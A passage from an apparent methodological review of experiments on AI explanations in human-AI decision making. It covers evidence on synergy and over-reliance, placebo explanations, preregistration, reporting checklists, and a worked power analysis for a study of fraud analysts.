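Explanations don't appear to change synergy. In the 2024 data, it averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. This again compares different experiments, but the direct test by Bansal and colleagues had a similar result. People judging beer reviews got 82% right alone, and the AI got 84%. Together they achieved synergy without an explanation, reaching 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the answer.

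Whether people or the AI are better at the task matters much more. In the 2024 data, people working with the AI beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People classified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's 73%. People who know a subject well are probably better at telling when the AI has made a mistake.

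As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, synergy of this kind should become harder to achieve. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who catches a few very serious errors may be worth keeping involved even if the AI is more accurate on average. Most of the experiments they pooled didn't measure this benefit.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
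| AI with explanations beats no support | Haag: 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | Includes the benefit of the AI's answer | Survives, but says little about explanations |
| Explanations improve accuracy beyond the AI's answer | Haag: 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Not significant without the high-risk studies | At most a very small average gain; larger gains on some tasks |
| One type of explanation is best | Haag: no significant difference between three types | Wide intervals and broad categories | Unsupported, but the types may still differ |
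| Explanations reduce over-reliance | Vasconcelos and colleagues: fewer errors accepted on large mazes | Every faulty explanation exposed its error | Fails in general; holds when errors become easy to see |
| Explanations raise confidence regardless of correctness | Kim and colleagues: higher confidence in right and wrong answers | Twelve hard questions and an AI that was wrong half the time | Survives as a common effect |
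| Explanations raise acceptance regardless of correctness | Kim and colleagues: about 9 points for right answers, 7 for wrong ones | Other experiments found the opposite for wrong answers | Common, but depends on the task and explanation |
| Explanations produce human-AI synergy | Bansal and colleagues: synergy with and without explanations | Three tasks, with an AI chosen to match people's accuracy | Unsupported |

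## What standards should new studies meet?

Most of the weak results so far come from choices researchers made before anyone took part. The table lists eight requirements based on these failures.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the smallest effect that matters before collecting data | Choosing a margin that suits the result | Someone has to put a price on errors |
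| Compare with AI-only support and with the AI alone | Crediting the explanation with the benefit of the AI's answer | One more group of people (scoring the AI alone needs none) |
| Include a placebo explanation | Crediting the content when any extra panel would have had the same effect | Another group of people |
| Use enough people, cases and AI errors | Missing real effects and exaggerating the ones that reach significance | Participants' time |
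| Preregister an analysis that models both people and cases | False positives from treating related decisions as independent | Planning and statistical help |
| Report intervals, with an equivalence test for any claim of no effect | Reporting "not significant" as "no effect" | Little, unless the study needs a larger sample to show equivalence |
| Limit conclusions to the kinds of people and tasks sampled | Turning a finding about crowdworkers into one about doctors | A less striking abstract |
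| Publish the data for every decision | Contradictions that nobody can resolve, as on the reoffending task | Removing identifying details; some employers will refuse |

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but tells people nothing they can use. In the chess study *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), some players read "This move is the most advantageous" about a move the AI had already recommended. Others read that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn", an idea they could apply to later puzzles.

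Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies used this comparison and describes a proposal to use placebos instead.

A later experiment by the same team suggests that studies should add a placebo group to the usual no-explanation group rather than replace it. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. They practised with useful explanations, placebo explanations or none, then took a test without help. Those who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but did not differ significantly from the no-explanation group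 (p = 0.07). The published statistics imply standardised effects of about 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

The useful explanations looked better against the placebo because the placebo group did slightly worse than the AI-only group, which got no explanations. That difference may have been chance, but a placebo that distracts people would make even a useless explanation look good, so a study also needs an AI-only group. The comparison with that group is the one that matters to an organisation deciding whether to switch explanations on. A study needs the placebo group if it makes claims about why an explanation works or collects ratings of trust or satisfaction.

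A placebo also has to be believable. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts rated their information much worse when they saw placebo explanations than when they saw none, although they had the same payment data in both cases. A better placebo would match the real explanation in length and layout but restate what the analyst already knows, such as that the risk score is above the review threshold. An explanation borrowed from another case would look more convincing, but it might mislead people.

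### What preregistration can and can't do

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. Rong and colleagues say the plan should include the hypotheses, the measures, the rules for excluding data and the sample size. Preregistration matters because studies of explanations measure many things. A study with five outcomes and three kinds of explanation makes 15 comparisons. If these are independent and no explanation has any effect, there is about a 54% chance that at least one comparison will be statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

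Preregistration takes some time, but researchers can still run unplanned analyses as long as they label them. Preregistration can't fix a poor comparison, however, such as the preregistered one in the apartment-price experiments that changed two things at once.

Fixing a margin in advance doesn't help if researchers ignore it in their conclusions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of energy forecasts, using language models instead of people as judges. Their rule was to call an effect negligible only if 95% of the probability fell on odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20. When they compared the fullest display with the barest in their first experiment, only 34.8% fell in that range.

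The comparison that isolated the effect of the written explanation gave an odds ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.48. Accuracy without the explanation was 42%, so the data are compatible with a fall to about 25% or a rise to about 51%. The experiment was inconclusive by the team's own rule, but the abstract states that explanations don't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks.

Readers can make such checks themselves if researchers publish their data. Most checks need only a file with one row per decision, containing a code for the person, a code for the case, the condition, the AI's answer, the person's answer, the right answer and the time taken. Many employers could release such a file without revealing anything about their customers.

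### Where existing proposals agree and conflict

Amarasinghe and colleagues set out four requirements for testing explanations. They say a study should use the real task and judge performance by the organisation's own goals; use real data; recruit the people who do the job; and have a sound strategy for inference, covering sample size, comparison groups and analysis.

Peters and Carman propose that researchers justify their sample size, report any participant background that could affect responses, and state how far their results generalise. Their audit found no sign that participants were asked about technical experience in 107 of the 152 studies aimed at lay users. Rong and colleagues also recommend a power analysis, participants who resemble the intended users, and a comparison group without explanations.

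Medicine has reporting checklists for AI studies. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the AI, the expertise its users need and an analysis of its errors. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which covers small, early studies in live care. Both are guides to reporting, and Vasey and colleagues warn that a study can follow their checklist and still be unsound.

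These proposals broadly agree that studies should report who took part, what the participants did and how the researchers analysed the results. They differ on comparison groups. Rong and colleagues consider a group without explanations important, while DECIDE-AI makes any comparison group optional because early clinical studies are usually too small to show whether a tool works. Both positions are reasonable for the stage of research they address.

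Sources also disagree about whether to measure trust. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants suggested self-reported trust as one measure. The DECIDE-AI group left out both trust and interpretability because it found no accepted way to measure either. Its caution is supported by a Dagstuhl speaker's finding that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. Studies can include trust as a secondary outcome, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether an explanation works.

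The Dagstuhl advice on AI errors conflicts most directly with the need for adequate power. For a study with 20 medical images, the seminar suggested including three AI mistakes, because more might damage participants' trust. Under the assumptions of the plan below, a study with three errors and 60 experts per group could reliably detect only changes of about 22 percentage points or more in how often people catch the errors. It would be better to keep the error rate realistic and give people more cases.

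The seminar also did not settle whether participants should be told the AI's real accuracy or a set figure such as 95%. They need the real figure, because participants given a false one can't work out when to follow the AI.

Few journals require the AI checklists, even in medicine. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, reviewed 65 trials from 52 medical journals. In May 2023, two of those journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

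Journal requirements may improve reporting. Trials in journals that required the general checklist met a median of 92% of its items, compared with 82% in journals that required neither checklist, though stricter journals may attract better trials. Only 20% of all the trials stated the AI's version. Many social science journals already require authors to justify their sample size, and Peters and Carman want AI journals to do the same.

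### A complete plan for 180 analysts

Suppose a payment company employs 300 analysts. Its AI flags suspicious payments and recommends blocking or releasing each one, and 10% of these recommendations are wrong. The company wants to know whether a short explanation helps analysts correct the AI's errors. All the numbers in this plan are invented, but the reading times are close to those of the fraud analysts.

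Reading the explanation takes about 10 seconds, which costs 10 cents at $36 an hour, or $10 per 100 cases. An uncorrected error also costs $10 on average, so analysts must correct one more of the ten errors in every 100 cases to cover the cost. The smallest effect that matters is therefore a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of AI errors corrected, provided nothing else changes.

The researchers randomly assign analysts to three groups of 60, which receive the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with a real explanation, or the recommendation with a placebo explanation. From the company's records, they draw 1,000 payments whose true status was later confirmed, including 100 that the AI got wrong. Each analyst judges 200 of these payments, including 20 AI errors, so the error rate matches the rate at work. Each set of 200 goes to one analyst in each group, which keeps the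 difficulty equal across groups.

All participants learn that the AI is wrong about one time in ten. Before the test, they practise on 40 other cases with feedback, because Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest measuring differences only after analysts have trained and had their performance reviewed. The whole exercise takes about three hours per person.

The precision follows from the variance formula for people and items. Suppose analysts' correction rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the leftover variation in single decisions is 48 points, and the explanation's effect varies between errors by 10 points. The variance of the difference between two groups is then:

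2 × 12²/60 + 2 × 48²/(60 × 20) + 10²/100 = 4.8 + 3.8 + 1.0 = 9.6

The standard error is therefore 3.1 points, which gives the study about 90% power to detect a gain of 10 points. An observed gain above about 6 points would be statistically significant, and one below about 5 would show that the gain from explanations is too small to make them worthwhile. A result between 5 and 6 would establish neither. A significant gain of 7 points wouldn't prove that explanations are worthwhile, because its confidence interval would run from about 1 to 13.

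The preregistered analysis is a logistic regression on the planted errors. It accounts for differences in analysts' skill, in the errors' difficulty and in the explanation's effect from one error to another. It keeps everyone in their assigned group, however quickly they worked. The researchers compare the explanation with the placebo only if the explanation first beats AI-only support, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

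The study tests its results early once, after 30 people in each group have finished. Testing twice at the usual threshold would raise the false positive rate to about 8%, so the study stops early only if p is below 0.005, which requires an observed difference of about 12 points. Otherwise it continues to the full sample and tests again at a threshold of 0.048.

Explanations could also affect the other 180 cases per person, in which the recommendation is right. If they made analysts wrongly overrule one more of these recommendations in every hundred, that would cancel nine tenths of the benefit of a 10-point gain, because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. If analysts wrongly overrule about 8% of right recommendations and differ from one another by 5 points, the standard error of a change in that rate is about 1 point, as large as that increase. The study can therefore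 show whether explanations help analysts correct errors, but probably not whether they save money overall.

Comparing the analysts with the AI alone could be the most useful part. If the AI alone is right on 90% of cases, and analysts correct half of its errors but wrongly overrule 8% of its correct recommendations, the analysts are right on 87.8%. If explanations raised the correction rate to 60%, the analysts would be right on 88.8%, still worse than accepting every recommendation. Unless the AI's errors do more harm than the analysts' own, the company should first try to reduce how often analysts overrule correct recommendations.

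### The same question with six experts

Many workplaces have few experts, so researchers need to collect more judgments from each one. Suppose six analysts each judge the same 1,200 cases over 12 sessions. The researchers group the sessions into pairs, one with explanations and one without, and randomise the order within each pair so that practice affects both conditions about equally. Each case appears with an explanation for three of the analysts and without one for the other three.

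Every analyst now sees 120 AI errors. With the same assumptions as before, the standard error is 3.7 points and the minimum detectable gain is about 10 points, almost as good as in the larger study. But these figures apply only to these six analysts. If the explanation's effect varies between analysts by 8 points, the true gain would have to be about 17 points for the study to detect an average effect among similar analysts.

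Sequential testing can shorten the study if the effect is large. The researchers might test the results after 4, 8 and 12 sessions, with thresholds of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 standard errors, which together keep the false positive rate at 5%. They would stop after four sessions if they observed a gain of at least about 22 points, or after eight if the gain was at least about 11 points. Sequential testing doesn't make a sample of six people more representative.

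Pooling experts across sites can give a study enough statistical power. Ten sites with six experts each could agree on a single protocol, outcome and analysis, and commit to publishing every site's results. Each expert would then need only 400 cases. The last column of this table assumes that the explanation's average effect varies between sites by 6 points.

| | 180 analysts at one company | Six experts at one site | Six experts at each of ten sites |
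|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions per person | One of three | With and without explanations | With and without explanations |
| Cases per person | 200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| AI errors per person | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| Total working time, with practice | 540 hours | 93 hours | 330 hours |
| Gain detectable with 80% power | 9 points | 10 points for these six, 17 for similar experts | 9 points |
| Who the result covers | Analysts at this company | These six experts | Experts at similar sites |

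The single-site study also omits the placebo, which would add about seven hours per person, so it can't show whether the explanation's content made the difference. It also can't rule out carry-over between sessions, which would make it underestimate the benefit. Pooling data from several sites wouldn't solve either problem.

### Objections to stricter standards

The most common complaint is cost. In the larger plan, the analysts' time costs about $19,000, and preparing the cases and software would add to that. But if the company's 300 analysts each review 400 cases a day, reading explanations costs it $12,000 a day, so the analysts' time in the trial costs less than two days of reading explanations that might not help. University teams don't save money when a company drops unhelpful explanations. Their best option is for several groups to run one adequate study together instead of several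 inadequate ones.

Delay is harder to avoid. Three hours of work per analyst fits into a week, but approvals and case preparation can take months. A company that doesn't want to wait can introduce explanations to randomly chosen teams first and use the teams that don't have them yet as the comparison group.

The AI in a study may be obsolete before the results appear. The results may not apply to its replacement, because a new model may make different errors, and people who learned to catch the old ones may miss the new ones. Vasey and colleagues accept changes to the system during early studies, so that later trials can use a stable version. After a trial, researchers can run each new model on the same recorded cases, which needs no participants. If it makes similar errors and gives similar explanations, the old result is still a reasonable guide. If not, they should repeat the test with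 people. Readers can't make this comparison or repeat the test unless they know which version the trial used.

The standard a study must meet should depend on what its researchers claim. If journals applied strict rules to every study, they would discourage small, exploratory studies meant only to find problems.

| | Exploratory | Confirmatory | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What goes wrong, and which design deserves a test? | Does the explanation improve a stated outcome? | Does it help in daily work, and at what cost? |
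| Comparison | Optional | AI-only support, a placebo and the AI alone | The current tool, with teams switching at random times |
| AI system | May change during the study | Fixed | May change, with every version recorded |
| Sample | A stated reason is enough | Enough people, cases and AI errors for the smallest effect that matters | Staff who do the job, over months |
| Analysis | Open-ended and labelled as such | Preregistered | Preregistered, with continuous monitoring of errors |
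| Strongest claim | This is worth testing | It works for people and cases like these | It works here, with these versions |

A deployment study has no placebo, because staff who make real decisions shouldn't have to read meaningless panels. Mistakes can also be harder to detect than in recorded cases, since a company that blocks an honest customer may never find out. Researchers can address this by planting recorded cases with known answers in the normal queue, as the mammography study did. Staff should agree to this in advance without knowing which cases are planted.

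If the company planted two AI errors per analyst each week, it would get 600 checks a week from its 300 analysts, enough to detect a 10-point fall in the correction rate from one week to the next. The plan should specify in advance how large a fall would lead the company to switch off the explanations.
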